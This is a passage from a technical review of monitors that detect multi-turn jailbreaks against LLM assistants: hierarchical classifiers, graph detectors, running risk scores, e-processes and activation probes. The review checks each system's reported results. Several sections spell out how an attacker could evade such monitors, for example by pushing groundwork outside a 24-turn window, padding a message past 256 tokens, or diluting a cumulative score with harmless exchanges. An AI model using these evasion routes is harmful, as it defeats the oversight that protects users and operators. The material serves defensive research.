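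Kim concludes that the best list version statistically matches the best full-conversation version, because the difference between 93.8% and 99.0% was not significant. But with only three runs of each, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The lists also leave out the assistant's answers, and Kim acknowledges that a monitor could therefore miss signs that the model had begun to comply. In the bank conversation, the list would omit the refusal in exchange 4 that makes the caller's next claim suspicious.

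### A two-level classifier, step by step

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (June 2026), by Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler, describes a classifier that processes each turn before processing the conversation as a whole.

1. **Turn encoder.** The detector marks each message as coming from the user or the assistant and cuts or pads it to 256 tokens. A pretrained text model, multilingual E5-base, then converts the message into numbers. It produces one list of 768 numbers as a summary of the turn and another list for each token. At this stage no information passes between turns.
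2. **Self-attention over the summaries.** The detector adds an empty slot for the conversation as a whole, along with information about each turn's position and speaker. It then compares the summaries with one another. A pattern such as returning to a refused topic can show up here.
3. **Cross-attention to the tokens.** The detector also compares each summary with every token in the conversation, so it can still use a revealing phrase that the turn's summary has blurred. It repeats this step and the previous one in each of four layers. (One table in the paper gives three layers, but the main results use four.)
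4. **Pooling.** The detector computes a weighted average of the turns, with weights learned in training, and adds it to the slot for the whole conversation.
5. **Output.** A final layer converts the result into a probability that the conversation is an attack. In the reported tests, the detector flagged a conversation at 0.5 or above.

The detector reads at most the latest 24 turns. It also drops the assistant's final answer, so it classifies the conversation using only the history up to the last user message.

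### What separate encoding costs

Transformers, the type of neural network behind all these monitors, need much more compute on long inputs because attention compares every token with every other token. If the detector joined 24 turns of 256 tokens into one text of 6,144 tokens, each layer would compare 6,144², or about 37.7 million, pairs of tokens. Encoding the turns separately takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, comparisons per layer, 24 times fewer.

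The second level adds little to that count. It has 25 items: the 24 turn summaries and the slot for the whole conversation. In each of its four layers, self-attention among these items takes 25² = 625 pairs, and cross-attention takes 25 × 6,144 = 153,600. With the encoder's 12 layers included, the total is about 19.5 million pairs, compared with about 453 million for a 12-layer encoder reading the joined text.

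However, the rest of the network processes each token individually, so joining the turns doesn't change that part of the computation. If the encoder has the usual proportions for its size, this per-token work takes about 43.5 billion multiplications per layer for 6,144 tokens. Attention adds about 58 billion for the joined text, or 2.4 billion for separate turns. The second level also has to convert all 6,144 tokens into a form that cross-attention can use, which takes about 7 billion multiplications per layer. Altogether, the two-level design needs roughly half as much computation as joining the turns.

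The saving also depends on length. The average conversation in Hu and colleagues' test has 9.3 turns and 1,962 tokens, and the same estimate gives a saving of only about 5% for a conversation of that size, partly because the encoder pads short turns. A live system could save more by storing the encodings of earlier messages, since a new message does not change them. The largest saving over a prompted monitor probably comes from model size, since the turn encoder has 278 million parameters and the Llama model in the comparison has 70 billion. Hu and colleagues report no running times to confirm this.

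### Training data and results

The training set contains 98,626 conversations, of which 49% are attacks. A conversation counts as an attack if any assistant turn contains harmful content that the user obtained by manipulation. Half of the attacks disguise the request with a persona, an academic purpose or a fictional setting. The rest use methods such as gradual escalation, rephrasing after refusals and split tasks, and only 253 use context narrowing.

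The test set has 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 are attacks and 8,182 are harmless. The harmless ones come mainly from UltraChat, a collection of synthetic dialogues, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows results for the detector, versions of it with parts removed, and prompted models.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
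| Llama 3.3 70B, majority of three checks | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, any of three checks | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Zscaler, plain average of turns | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Zscaler, cross-attention only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Zscaler, self-attention only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Zscaler, full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |

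The three checks gave Llama the full conversation with separate prompts about the user's intent, the potential harm and known attack patterns. Requiring two of the three to agree gave almost the same result as showing the model only the last four turns, so access to the full transcript was evidently not enough for this model.

Hu and colleagues attribute the detector's lead to its design, and the comparison with the plain average supports part of this. With the same turn encoder, comparing the turns instead of averaging them raised recall by 16.5 percentage points and lowered the false-positive rate. Self-attention accounted for most of the gain in recall, while adding cross-attention nearly halved the false positives.

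But the plain average, a very simple classifier, came close to Claude Opus 4.7. Every Zscaler version was trained on nearly 100,000 conversations similar to those in the test, and the Claude models had no comparable training. The training and test sets both take ordinary harmless conversations from the same four public collections. Much of Zscaler's lead over the prompted models may therefore come from its training data. Recall also rose with each Claude model in the table, so the comparison could soon be out of date.

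Hu and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.869 for Claude Opus 4.7. But the precision and recall they report give an F1 of only 0.840, which makes the lead over Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.10 instead of the 0.07 in the abstract.

### How far the Zscaler results carry over

Hu and colleagues work for a company that sells security products, and no independent team took part in the test. They compared detectors with one to five layers on the test set itself, and the four-layer version in the headline result had the highest recall. The others had recall between 89.8% and 91.5%, so choosing the version by its test-set recall may have raised the headline figure slightly.

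About 55% of the test attacks are synthetic conversations that Hu and colleagues generated for the benchmark. The labels are inconsistent because the outside sources define an attack differently, and some definitions may include failed attempts. Attacks make up 41.7% of the test set, so precision would be far lower than the reported 95.9% in live traffic, where attacks are rare.

The paper gives no error rates by source, so a serious weakness on one source could go unnoticed. At the published rates, the detector missed about 465 attacks, so it could have missed nearly all of the 469 context-narrowing attacks in the test set and still achieved its overall recall. It also raised about 231 false alarms. If all of these were among the 1,246 harmless conversations that Hu and colleagues generated to resemble attacks, the false-positive rate for that group would be 18.5%. The real figures are probably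 less extreme, but an operator would need them before trusting the detector with customers who ask sensitive questions.

An attacker could exploit the detector's length limits. The detector reads only 24 turns, or 12 exchanges, so an attacker could lay the groundwork early, talk about something else, and make the request once the groundwork falls outside those turns. An attacker might also put the request at the end of a long message, because the detector reads only 256 tokens of each turn. The paper's threat model includes a user who adapts to the assistant's answers, but every test used recorded conversations, so no attacker could try either method.

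Dropping the final answer lets the detector run before the target model replies. However, the training labels depend on what the assistant wrote, so the detector has to predict any harmful content that appears only in the final answer. Hu and colleagues define a way to score a conversation after each turn but publish results only for complete conversations, so it is unclear how often the detector would flag a conversation before any harm was done.

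### A graph of the conversation

*An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents G-Guard, a detector that represents a conversation as a network. G-Guard extracts the things mentioned in each new user message and the relations between them. It makes each thing a node, adds a node for the message itself, and merges the result with the network from earlier messages. It can then link a vague follow-up question to a dangerous subject that the user named several turns before.

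G-Guard also searches a database of single questions labelled harmful or harmless for the one most similar to the conversation, and adds it to the graph, with its label, as another node. A graph neural network, which updates each node using information from its neighbours, then classifies the new message. If the graph grows too large, G-Guard keeps mainly the parts linked to the messages it weights most heavily.

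Huang and colleagues tested G-Guard on conversations generated with one attack method, ActorAttack, from three sets of questions. Its recall was 100% on HarmBench, 79% on JailbreakBench and 96% on questions written by ChatGPT. Llama Guard and another guard model, WildGuard, had recall between 0% and 2%. Those two models received only the user's messages, but Llama Guard also failed in Shen and colleagues' later test, which gave it the full transcript and the candidate answer. Outperforming Llama Guard on this kind of attack is therefore weak evidence that a new detector works well.

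The perfect score on HarmBench doesn't measure false alarms. Accuracy equals recall for every system on that set, which implies that it contained only attacks. On JailbreakBench, about half of the test items were harmless, and G-Guard's precision of 75% implies that it flagged about 26% of them. Without the database lookup, it flagged about 66% of the harmless items, so the lookup accounts for much of its performance.

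This lookup may also have made the test too easy. The database takes its attack questions from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and GPT-4o, and the test conversations come from the same kinds of source. Huang and colleagues don't describe any step to keep the original questions behind the test conversations out of the database. If one of those questions was there, G-Guard could retrieve it with its correct label. They acknowledge that G-Guard's performance on new types of attack is uncertain, and that trimming the network may remove important context when an attack is spread over many turns.

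### Building training data without shortcuts

A classifier learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data, which may have little to do with attacks. If the attacks come from one collection and the harmless conversations from another, it can score well by recognising the collection. Fomin, who works at the security vendor Zenity, measured how much this can distort a test. The experiment used 105,000 single prompts from 18 datasets and classifiers that took a language model's internal activity as input. Six of the datasets contained only attacks, and five contained only harmless text.

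When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the classifier ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. When Fomin instead tested it on each dataset in turn after training on the others, that figure fell to 91.2%. The false-positive rate on harmless emails from Enron rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

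The gap remained large even on datasets that contain both attacks and harmless text, so using only those datasets is not a complete solution. Seven standard corrections also failed to close the gap. The experiment shows that a test on familiar datasets can be badly misleading, but it does not prove that shortcuts caused the gap, because the result barely changed when Fomin removed the 14 features that looked most like shortcuts.

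Conversation datasets carry the same risk. In Kim's training data, the harmless conversations came from one collection and the attacks from others. Llama Guard then caught 98% of the attacks in one test and about 24% in another with the same list format. One possible explanation is that the model learned to recognize the source of a conversation instead of the attack.

Hard negatives make such shortcuts less useful. In MTID, the same automated agent develops both the harmful and the harmless requests into dialogues, so the topic and the agent's style are weak predictors of the label. Length may still predict the label, because harmful dialogues stop at the harm-enabling turn, while harmless ones continue until the agent has finished its enquiry.

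Hu and colleagues designed hard negatives to keep a classifier from relying on particular shortcuts. Their test set includes 278 long harmless conversations, so that length alone does not indicate an attack, and 190 harmless discussions of security testing. Another 390 harmless conversations contain polite follow-ups that resemble the messages an attacker sends after a refusal. However, all 390 have four turns, while all 75 attacks from one outside source have five, so a classifier could separate these two groups by counting turns.

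Length also complicates their explanation of how the detector works. At turn 21, cross-attention gave the text about 16 times more weight in attacks than in harmless conversations, which they interpret as a learned sensitivity to escalation. But many of the generated attacks are long, while conversations from UltraChat, the largest harmless source, have at most 14 turns and so can't give any weight to turn 21. The paper describes no matching by length, so part of the difference may come from conversation length.

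Synthetic hard negatives are not enough, because generated text has its own style. Sheta and Masoudi's detector performed well when the harmless conversations were synthetic but much worse on real ones from WildChat. Thresholds chosen on the synthetic data did not transfer either. An operator should therefore include harmless conversations from its own service, especially those that a previous filter wrongly blocked.

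It is less certain how much hard negatives improve a classifier. Hu and colleagues did not train a version without them, so their results do not isolate the effect. Hard negatives are at least necessary for measuring false alarms, because a classifier that rarely flags casual conversations may still flag a customer with an unusual but honest request.

Training and test data also need to be split carefully. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that shared a first or last user message, or two or more opening or closing turns, with a training conversation. This removes copies but not paraphrases. Splitting by original request, as in MTID, also keeps paraphrases of a request in the same set. An operator can use both methods and then, like Fomin, hold out a complete source for testing.

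The most useful training data for the bank would pair each fraudulent caller's conversation with a staff-written one in which a genuine relative asks about the same services, meets the same refusal and writes at similar length. Staff could then check whether a simple classifier given only the number of turns, or only the name of the source, can predict the labels. If it can, the larger classifier can use the same shortcut.

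Where a pair differs only in the registered form, the classifier also needs the result of the register check as part of its input.

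## Keeping a running risk score from turn to turn

A classifier that reads whole conversations has to reread the transcript each time the user writes. If each exchange at the bank takes 200 tokens and a conversation lasts 40 exchanges, the classifier processes 164,000 tokens in total. A monitor that reads only the new exchange each time processes 8,000, but it has to store a summary of the earlier exchanges, called its state, and update it after each new one. The simplest state is a single risk score.

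A running score also still reflects early messages that fall outside a length limit, such as the two-level classifier's 24-turn limit. But the monitor can't recover a detail that seemed unimportant at the time. For example, a score alone doesn't record the caller's question in exchange 2 that makes the claim in exchange 5 suspicious.

The operator needs to store the state with the conversation's identifier, the monitor's version and a record of any blocks. If a user edits an earlier message, the score should not return to its earlier value, because an attacker could then erase evidence of a failed attempt.

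### Update rules

Suppose the bank's monitor gives each exchange an evidence value, positive if the exchange looks more like part of an attack and negative if it looks more like ordinary use. The monitor raises an alarm when the running score reaches 1.5. The first five exchanges get −0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7.

| Rule | How the score changes | What the monitor stores | Score after exchange 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
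| Maximum so far | Keep the larger of the old score and the new value | One number | 0.7 |
| Average | Divide the total by the number of exchanges | Total and count | 0.34 |
| Plain sum | Add the new value | One number | 1.7 |
| Decayed sum | Multiply the old score by 0.8, then add the new value | One number | 1.38 |
| Cumulative sum with reset | Add the new value and replace a negative result with 0 | One number | 1.9 |
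| Learned hidden state | A trained network combines the old state with the new message | Hundreds or thousands of numbers | Depends on training |

Under the cumulative sum with reset, the scores are 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.9. The alarm comes at exchange 5, one exchange before the data leaks, although no single exchange scores close to 1.5 on its own.

The maximum score doesn't reflect accumulation, and an average dilutes a late attack. If nine exchanges score 0.1 and the tenth scores 0.9, the average is only 0.18. Giving later exchanges more weight helps little. *Peak + Accumulation* examines a formula whose weights rise evenly from 1 to 2, which brings the average in this example to only 0.21. A weighted average also can't exceed the highest single score, so a conversation that scores 0.5 at every exchange never reaches a threshold of 0.7, however long it runs.

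A plain sum can raise false alarms in long conversations if harmless exchanges score slightly above zero. At 0.05 each, 30 of them trigger an alarm. If harmless exchanges score below zero, an attacker can use them to lower the sum before starting the attack. Ten exchanges at −0.2 would bring it to −2.0, and the five exchanges at the bank would then raise it only to −0.3.

The reset at zero removes that credit, but an attacker can still lower the score by putting harmless questions between the suspicious ones. After exchange 4, six harmless exchanges at −0.2 would bring the bank's score from 1.2 back to zero. A decayed sum has a similar weakness. With a factor of 0.8 and steady evidence, the sum levels off at five times the evidence per exchange, so an attacker who stays below 0.3 per exchange never reaches 1.5.

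Yan and colleagues applied the cumulative sum with reset to multi-turn jailbreaks in SafeDream, which uses a language model's internal activity as evidence. SafeDream converts each risk score into log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of an attack), subtracts a baseline, and adds the result to the running score. If the running score is high but below the threshold, SafeDream simulates several possible continuations, some with attack messages and some with harmless ones. It raises an early alarm if the two groups lead to very different scores. Its false-positive rate ranged from 6.6% to 8.0% across three benchmarks.

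The baseline is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. Yan and colleagues write that this keeps the score near zero in such conversations, but it does so only if the evidence hardly varies. Otherwise, the reset discards some low values and keeps the high ones, so the score tends to grow with the square root of the conversation's length and would be about twice as high after 20 harmless exchanges as after five. Subtracting somewhat more than the harmless average prevents this growth but makes the monitor slower to respond to weak evidence.

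### False alarms over the whole conversation

Every update is another chance for a false alarm. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 exchanges is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Real checks are not independent, because one customer's messages tend to be about the same subject. The true figure could be anywhere from 1%, if the same conversations set off the monitor every time, to 20%, if no conversation sets it off twice.

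Allowing each of the 20 checks a false-alarm rate of 0.05% keeps the total at or below 1%, but this works only if the operator knows the conversation's maximum length in advance. A better target, used in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026), is to limit the probability that the monitor *ever* raises a false alarm.

A sequential test can meet that target. Suppose a filter flags 10% of harmless exchanges and 40% of exchanges in attacks. A flag is four times as likely in an attack as in a harmless conversation, and an exchange without a flag is two-thirds as likely (60% against 90%). The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 4 after each flag and by 2/3 after each exchange without one. In a harmless conversation, the average factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average.

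If the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 100, at most 1% of harmless conversations will ever set it off. If more than 1% did, stopping each conversation at the alarm would give an average score above 1, which is impossible when the average factor is 1. Statisticians call this kind of score an e-process, and the limit on false alarms follows from Ville's inequality. The limit holds however often the score is inspected, as *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) explains.

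Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so the score becomes a sum with an alarm at ln 100, or about 4.6. The cumulative sum with reset lacks this guarantee because it discards negative evidence and in effect starts a new test each time. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) allows resets by giving each new test a smaller share of the permitted error. For a total error of 1%, its formula would require a score, before taking logarithms, of about 164 in the first test, 658 in the second and 1,480 in the third.

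The guarantee makes detection slower. In the example with the filter, the score can reach 100 within five exchanges only if the filter flags at least four of them, which happens in about 9% of attacks and about 0.05% of harmless conversations. For short conversations, a threshold of 100 is therefore far stricter than the 1% limit requires. If the bank's five evidence values were natural logarithms of such factors, an alarm at 1.5 would guarantee only that at most 22% of harmless conversations set it off.

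The average factor must also be at most 1 given everything that has already happened in the same conversation, not just across all traffic. Suppose the filter flags every exchange in 10% of harmless conversations, perhaps because they are about a relative's account, and none in the rest. It still flags 10% of harmless exchanges, but each flagged conversation reaches a score of 256 after four exchanges, so the false-alarm rate is 10% instead of 1%.

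Researchers have applied these tests to several tasks involving language models. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) and *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) use them to look for watermarks (statistical patterns hidden in generated text) while the text is still arriving. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) covers audits in which the auditor chooses each test after seeing the earlier results. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses an e-process to decide when a model has generated enough candidate answers. It avoids Abraham Wald's classical sequential test because that test's guarantee was not designed for a score that is checked after every response.

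*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) comes closest to a conversation monitor. It updates its score after each complete response and looks for signs that a compromised server is leaking the model's weights. Its guarantee holds only if the calibration data and the live traffic have the same distribution of prompts and come from the same model, hardware and serving software. If a bank launched a new product, for example, its customers' prompts could change overnight and break the first condition. None of these works is about users who spread an attack over several messages, so the method is still untested against such attacks.

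### Scores from a fixed formula

The Conversational Risk Accumulation framework, which Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik present in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, combines three signals after each exchange:

- **Drift** measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening, using the angle between numerical representations of the two.
- **Accumulated information** covers the people, organisations and places that the assistant has discussed. Each disclosed fact adds between 0.05 for public and 0.35 for restricted information, and a nearly complete profile counts far more than a few scattered facts.
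- **Declining refusals** is the trend in the assistant's refusals over the last six exchanges.

The framework scales the signals, multiplies them by 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 in that order, and adds the results to get a score between 0 and 1. These signals would help little in the bank conversation, because the caller stays on one subject, the assistant refuses only once, and it discloses nothing about the customer until exchange 6.

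The formula also did poorly in its own test, which used 240 conversations of eight user messages each, half of them attacks and half harmless. Its AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation, was 0.598, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At a threshold chosen to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged 67% of the harmless conversations. On attacks that collect facts about a person, the AUROC was 0.159, so the formula usually ranked the harmless conversation higher. The harmless versions were about historical figures such as Marie Curie, and the software recognised more names in them than in the attacks, which were on fictional people.

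The reference implementation also recomputes the signals over the growing conversation, which loses much of the benefit of a running score. It took 73 milliseconds per exchange in conversations with eight user messages and 1,743 milliseconds in those with 128. Llama Guard took 84 milliseconds to check a complete eight-exchange transcript.

In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues take the evidence from language models with instructions instead. One prompt rates the latest message from 1 to 5. A second labels the conversation history safe or unsafe, and a third labels whether the assistant's answer may help someone do harm. If *R* is the rating and *W* is the combined strength of the warnings from the previous exchange, the score is

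*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × *W*.

The system answers normally if the score is 2.0 or lower, answers cautiously if it is above 2.0 but no higher than 3.5, and refuses if it is above 3.5. A message rated 3 would get a cautious answer on its own. If earlier warnings have a combined strength of 2, its score rises to 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 and the system refuses.

THRD adds a further penalty when the score has not fallen over three consecutive exchanges. Ma and colleagues describe this as a response to rising risk, but their condition also covers three equal scores. A harmless conversation with a constant score of 2.0 would therefore get the penalty and cautious answers from the third exchange on.

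Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small target models against two automated multi-turn attacks, Tempest and X-Teaming. The attacks succeeded in 73% to 100% of cases without a defence and in 0.2% to 4.0% with THRD. Two single-message defences, applied separately at each exchange, also kept Tempest's success rate below 7%, but X-Teaming still succeeded against them in 17.5% to 86.2% of cases. Analysing the conversation history therefore seems to matter mainly for X-Teaming.

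Most of the protection came from the prompts. Against X-Teaming on Llama 3 8B, removing the history analysis raised the attack's success rate from 1.6% to 26.1%, and removing the rating of the latest message raised it to 25.4%. Changing how the formula combined these judgments had little effect, and all seven versions kept Tempest's success rate below 2%.

This protection is slow, because THRD still rereads the history at each exchange. On a single RTX 4090 graphics card, the checks took about 15 seconds per exchange with one model and 22 with the other. That delay would be hard to accept in a customer-service chat.

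### Learned hidden states

A recurrent neural network replaces the hand-written formula with a list of numbers, its hidden state, and learns from examples how each message should change them. Both systems described here use a gated recurrent unit, or GRU. For each number in the state, a GRU calculates a gate *z* between 0 and 1 and updates the number as follows:

new state = (1 − *z*) × old state + *z* × candidate value.

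With *z* = 0.1, the network keeps 90% of the old value. This resembles a decayed sum, except that the decay rate depends on the message and the state so far.

Mishra and colleagues trained a small GRU, CRA-Net, on their three signals and five other features, including the length of the answer and the turn number. Its AUROC was 0.993 on the test where the fixed formula reached 0.598. The AUROC fell to 0.829 when they paraphrased the templates behind the conversations, retrained the network and repeated the test. A version trained to hide the type of attack it was processing reached 0.919 in both tests, so it probably relied less on particular wording.

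Both results come from attack types that were also in the training data. In an extended test, Mishra and colleagues left each of five attack types out of training in turn and tested the network on the omitted type. The second version's average AUROC was 0.647. For requests split into harmless-looking parts, it was 0.259, so the network usually rated harmless conversations as riskier than the attacks.

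The best reported result for CRA-Net also needs checking. In the extended test, the second version caught 90% of attacks at a threshold of 0.476 but flagged every ordinary conversation, all taken from users' chats with ChatGPT. At 0.492 it reportedly caught every attack and flagged none of the ordinary conversations. Raising a threshold can't increase the share of attacks caught, so the two results can't come from the same set of scores. Mishra and colleagues also chose the higher threshold using the same ordinary conversations on which they measured false alarms.

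On human-written attacks, the second version of CRA-Net had an AUROC of 0.929, while the guard model Qwen3Guard reached 0.997 without any training on the benchmark. The first version of CRA-Net detected only 20.7% of the human-written attacks at the threshold chosen on synthetic conversations.

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger GRU from the security company Highflame. A text encoder turns each user message into a list of numbers, giving more weight to words relevant to safety. The GRU uses this list to update its state, and a classifier then estimates the probability of an attack from the state and the latest message. Including the latest message lets the system catch an openly harmful request without waiting for evidence to build up. The GRU's state has three layers of 2,048 numbers each, so storing it would take about 12 kilobytes per conversation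 at the precision used in the paper.

They trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, about 20% of them malicious, and tested it on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations.

| Monitor | Recall | Precision | Average exchange of detection | Time per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 86% | 4.24 | 19 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 76% | 5.83 | 4 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 83% | 5.03 | 125 ms |
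| GPT-5 nano | 55% | 81% | 5.73 | 317 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 65% | 6.09 | 43 ms |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 11% | 62% | 8.00 | 77 ms |

These figures imply that DeepContext flagged about 28 of the 800 harmless conversations, or 3.5%. The speed is also promising, although the times for GPT-5 nano and Azure include network delays. The test data do not mark the turn that enables harm, so it is unclear whether DeepContext detected the attacks before any harm was done.

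Albrethsen and colleagues attribute DeepContext's lead to its hidden state. They found that four general and guard models did no better with the full conversation than with the last five exchanges, and three did worse, which fits the dilution that Sheta and Masoudi observed. But they did not test DeepContext without the hidden state. Its training data included other conversations from several of the test sources, so familiarity with those sources may explain part of the lead.

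### How much of the signal is length

A hidden state can also encode the number of exchanges, which in many datasets helps distinguish attacks from harmless conversations. In the DeepContext test, attacks had a median of seven exchanges and harmless conversations had a median of four. DeepContext reports no result for a score based on length alone. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case in CoSafe, a public dataset. All 750 gradual attacks had three user messages and all 1,050 other conversations had one, so counting user messages separated the two groups perfectly.

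In *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) measured how much length can contribute. They ran 7,525 automated Crescendo attacks on four target models and converted each message into a point in embedding space, where messages with similar words or meanings lie close together. Each conversation then formed a path. They used measures of the path's shape, such as total length, speed and the timing of sudden jumps, to train simple classifiers to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

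The AUROC was 0.991, and removing the number of exchanges from the input did not change it. Failed attacks normally used the full budget of eight exchanges, while successful attacks stopped after an average of 3.3. Longer conversations have longer paths, so the classifiers could still infer the number of exchanges from the path.

Ozmen and Majumdar then cut the conversations to their first six exchanges, and the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the classifier and the text representation. To estimate the contribution of length, they converted each AUROC into a distance *d* between the average successful and failed attack, measured in standard deviations. *d* was 3.35 for the full result and 0.74 for the best equal-length result. If length and shape are independent and both follow normal distributions, their squared distances add up, so length accounts for (3.35² − 0.74²)/3.35²,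 or about 95% of the total squared distance.

Some signal appeared early, with an AUROC of 0.61 from only the first two exchanges. Llama Guard's AUROC was 0.49 with the first four, but it was not designed to predict whether an attack will succeed.

But the equal-length test covers only the 2,926 conversations that lasted at least six exchanges. Of these, 21.9% were successful attacks, or about 640, which is 12% of the roughly 5,240 successes in the full set. The early signal therefore comes from attacks that took unusually long to succeed, and an operator looking at the second exchange can't know whether a conversation will last to the sixth.

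More importantly for monitoring, every conversation in the study was an attack. The classifiers learned to predict which attacks would succeed. Ozmen and Majumdar did not test whether the same path measures can distinguish an attack from a harmless conversation, so their suggestion that a monitor could use these measures to flag attacks in progress is still a proposal. Their advice to report results with and without equal lengths applies to any running score, including DeepContext's.

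### Acting on the score

THRD is the only one of the three systems that was tested against live attacks with its response to a rising score in place. Albrethsen and colleagues propose but did not test "adaptive friction", which would gradually reduce the assistant's privileges, restrict its access to sensitive databases or require a human check. Mishra and colleagues likewise present their escalating responses, and their plans for use in companies, agents and classrooms, as designs that still need testing.

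After THRD refuses one message, it refuses every later message in the conversation. Removing this rule raised X-Teaming's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 1.6% to 5.2%, so the rule does stop some attackers who try again. But Ma and colleagues measured over-refusal only on single harmless prompts, where there are no later messages to refuse. If each exchange had an independent 1% chance of a mistaken refusal, about 18% of harmless conversations would be cut off within 20 exchanges.

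## Using the target model's internal signals

Most monitors described so far work from the text of the conversation. The target model already processes that text, and the numbers it computes in doing so can help distinguish attacks from harmless conversations.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each list depends on the token and all the text before it. The activations at the end of the caller's sixth message to the bank can therefore reflect the refusal in exchange 4, even though the message doesn't mention it.

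A linear probe is a small classifier that turns such a list into a probability. It multiplies each activation *x* by a learned weight *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the sum:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*

probability = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−score</sup>)

Suppose a layer had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4, with *b* = −0.3. The score is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.6, which gives a probability of about 65%. Training sets the weights so that labelled attacks get high scores and harmless examples get low ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports that a few hundred labelled examples are enough.

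Only someone who runs the model's weights can use this method. Google can use it on Gemini, and a bank could use it on an open model running on the bank's own servers. A bank that uses a model through a provider's interface normally receives only text, so it would depend on the provider to run the probe.

The main attraction of probing the target model's internal signals is that it takes little extra compute. On Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe adds 4,096 multiplications per token, while a second model of the same size would need about 8 billion. Google DeepMind's probes are more elaborate, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that they still cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model used as a monitor.

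### From short prompts to long ones

A long conversation produces thousands of lists of activations, and the probe has to reduce them to one score. It can use only the last token, average over all tokens, or take the highest score of any token.

As with a running score, averaging token scores dilutes a short attack in a long text. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 100 tokens, but almost exactly −1 in a prompt of 900,000. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a long harmless text has more tokens, so one of them is more likely to score high by accident.

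Kramár and colleagues measured both effects with monitors for cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on shorter inputs. For the long tests, they combined requests with large amounts of code, and the harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless flagged |
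|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

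An attention probe computes a weighted average across tokens and learns the weights. The paper attributes false alarms on long prompts to this weighting, but in its results the probe raised no false alarms and missed 87.9% of attacks. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that computes the weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. This reduced the misses on long attacks to 3.0% without any long training prompts. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory.

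The new design did less for multi-turn attacks. The selected probe missed 26.3% of them, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, although it flagged fewer harmless conversations. The test attacks were synthetic and became openly malicious by the end, so attacks like the one on the bank would probably be harder to detect. More training examples of these attacks might help, since only 41 of the 3,175 examples were multi-turn attacks. The false-alarm rates are imprecise. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 61 harmless conversations, which would give the 11.5% a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

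This work informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also tested a staged system in which a language model checks only the cases where the probe is uncertain.

*NeuroFilter* (2026) proposes activation velocity, a signal for conversations. It measures how much the model's activations change with each new turn, so that a monitor can detect drift even if each message looks harmless.

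### Gradients in dialogue

A gradient describes how a small change in each of a model's parameters would affect some measure of its output. Developers use gradients to train models, but a detector can compute them without changing anything. GradSafe, the detector that Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues tested, works in three steps:

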